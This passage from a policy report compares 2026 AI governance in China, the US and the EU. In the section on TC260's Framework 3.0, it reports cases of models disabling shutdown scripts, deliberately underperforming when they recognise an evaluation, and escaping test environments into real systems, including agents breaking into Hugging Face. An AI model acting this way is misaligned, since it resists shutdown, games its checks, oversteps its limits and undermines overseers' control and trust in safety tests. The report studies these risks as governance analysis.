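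Xi also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, had been established in Shanghai, where governments signed its founding agreement. He promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programs over five years and cooperation centers with regional bodies such as the African Union. The Associated Press report *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) focused mainly on this offer of cooperation. Everything Xi announced for the organization's first years concerned access and training. He did not task it with testing models or setting limits on them.

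### Framework 3.0 on deception and self-improvement

TC260 released the third version of its governance framework on September 14, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, says the committee wrote it with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. Like the earlier versions, the framework is guidance, although China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) makes it sound more binding by saying "the Chinese government issued" it. But Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, told the state broadcaster's program *News 1+1* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company.

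The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a shift over the past year from models that answer questions to agents that carry out tasks. It also describes, in the official English quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a "self-accelerating trend" toward "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which can then do the same. TC260 wrote that people should be vigilant about whether the speed and direction of this process might exceed human anticipation and control. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 American order makes self-improvement a reason to cover a model.

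The passage on deception is more concrete. Among the risks of models themselves, TC260 lists behavior that departs from what developers expected. To complete a task, a model may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text gives three examples from industry reports:

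- Some models, told to shut down, edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some recognized that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favorable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and intruded into real systems outside.

The third example fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The independent evaluator METR reported the incident that August. TC260 concludes that such behavior challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. The validity of tests matters for every government in this comparison, because the American benchmark and the European duty to evaluate models both assume that tests reveal what a model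 can do.

TC260 also moved these passages. Its first version put loss of control under ethics. In 2026, the committee listed deception among the technical faults that engineers can look for and try to fix, alongside invented answers and attacks through malicious prompts. Escape from human control remains in a separate category of effects on society.

The general principles also go further than any binding Chinese rule. They call for active research on shared norms for handling "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) and for prompt measures against risks to human survival. But the same passage names innovation and development as the first priority. TC260 still lists foreign export controls as a risk to the supply of chips and software, and treats illegal output as a failure of model safety.

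### Alignment, political control or leadership

Specialists disagree about what China's new wording means. Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about alignment as researchers outside China usually understand it. She sees one sign that it does in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, since inherent risks include flaws in a model's design. But an essay in the Party's leading theory journal, published the day before the speech, treated human control more broadly, as including the preservation of human judgment and power. In that sense, a country could lose control even if every model followed instructions, for example if officials came to rely on AI for their decisions.

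Xi's two terms are weaker evidence than they appear, because they are TC260's category labels. In Framework 3.0, "inherent" risks (*neisheng*) include deceptive models, but also biased or badly labeled data and foreign restrictions on chips. "Secondary" risks (*yansheng*) are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, with escape from human control as the extreme case. A speechwriter could have chosen the terms simply to mention every kind of risk in three words.

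Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group argues that now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China needs to show that it shares foreign concerns if it wants to lead. When the models lagged, officials regarded dangers from the models themselves as distant and thought that regulating applications was enough. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees the Shanghai organization as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. She wants to see more countries join before she believes it is gaining influence.

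MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, reads the same statements as signs that China is willing to coordinate. Its memo is useful for finding quotations, but it can't settle the dispute because it collects only encouraging ones and mixes officials' statements with scientists'. For instance, it quotes Xi's call for human control but omits the complaint about national security that immediately follows.

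These readings are compatible, and Framework 3.0 supports the alignment reading more than the speech does. A government that only wanted to sound responsible had no need to describe a model disabling its own shutdown script. But TC260 published the framework in Chinese and English together, so it was also meant for foreigners. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more pre-release testing of models and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. A binding rule requiring tests for deception would be much better evidence than any of the current texts, because it would burden the companies that China wants to succeed.

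### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump visited Beijing in May, about six weeks after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. They also discussed an AI safety protocol, which Lee thought China had real reasons to support, particularly on misuse, cyberattacks that escalate and communication in a crisis. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, thought Washington should at least consider letting China share in using such models defensively. The export control that followed in June moved policy away from such sharing.

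The chip trade showed how much the rivalry had changed since 2023. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese AI companies, but Beijing held up the deal because some officials feared dependence on American technology.

Xi came to Washington in September for a three-day summit, where the two governments committed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. These are political commitments, which neither country's courts can enforce. The incident channel would work like a crisis hotline. If an AI agent running in one country attacked a power company in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. The channel would not stop anyone from building or releasing such an agent.

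The governments described the talks differently. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's readout of the leaders' meeting on September 24. According to the readout, Xi said that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI and that "AI must be kept under human control". It attributes to Trump the view that "AI concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so for a day the only official version of Trump's words came from Beijing.

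The White House later published the American version in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the fact sheet presents the two leaders as having agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The planned talks became the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In the Chinese readout, both men talk about "AI". Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, which is the usual subject of warnings about human extinction. But Trump was using the term as a more flattering name for the whole technology, including chatbots, so it is not evidence that the White House had taken up those warnings.

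Trump's other remarks that month confirm this. He called fears about AI a hoax. Two days before meeting Xi, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, and would reject any global mechanism to control it. On the morning of the meeting, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added: "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" By naming the Justice Department, he was proposing to prosecute people after they misuse AI, which Section 4 of his June order also provides for.

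He was partly right about China. Xi had not called for a slowdown, and in July had wanted AI to advance quickly. But ten days before the Oval Office meeting, TC260 had called for vigilance about the pace of AI development, and Xi had asked for early-warning systems and new laws, the kind of guardrails Trump had just rejected.

American officials were also accusing Chinese companies of copying their models. The June order had made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), The Next Web reported that month. In doing so, the agencies treated Chinese progress as a loss of American property. Xi's remark at the White House that the two countries should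 "not guard against each other" reads like a reply, although the readout does not mention distillation.

The first session under the new name was due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same month for the Chinese side's version and adds that the leaders planned to meet in Shenzhen in November and later in Florida. The September statements show that both governments planned a session, but they don't show that it took place. The earlier talks that Biden and Xi had promised never got past their first round in Geneva, which is a reason for caution.

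### The AI Act becomes enforceable

The EU did not take part in these talks, and its position in 2026 depended mostly on dates already in the AI Act. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can now demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines. Developers whose models were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

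In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. In May 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to replace the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates: December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU and the United States handle a model like Mythos differently. The EU's code of practice lists four risks for developers to always examine, including offensive hacking and loss of control. A European developer can't decline to assess these risks, and reports to a civilian office in the Commission under published criteria. The American order of June leaves out loss of control. But the Commission has no equivalent of the NSA to run its own classified test, and an American export control can prevent Europeans from getting the model.
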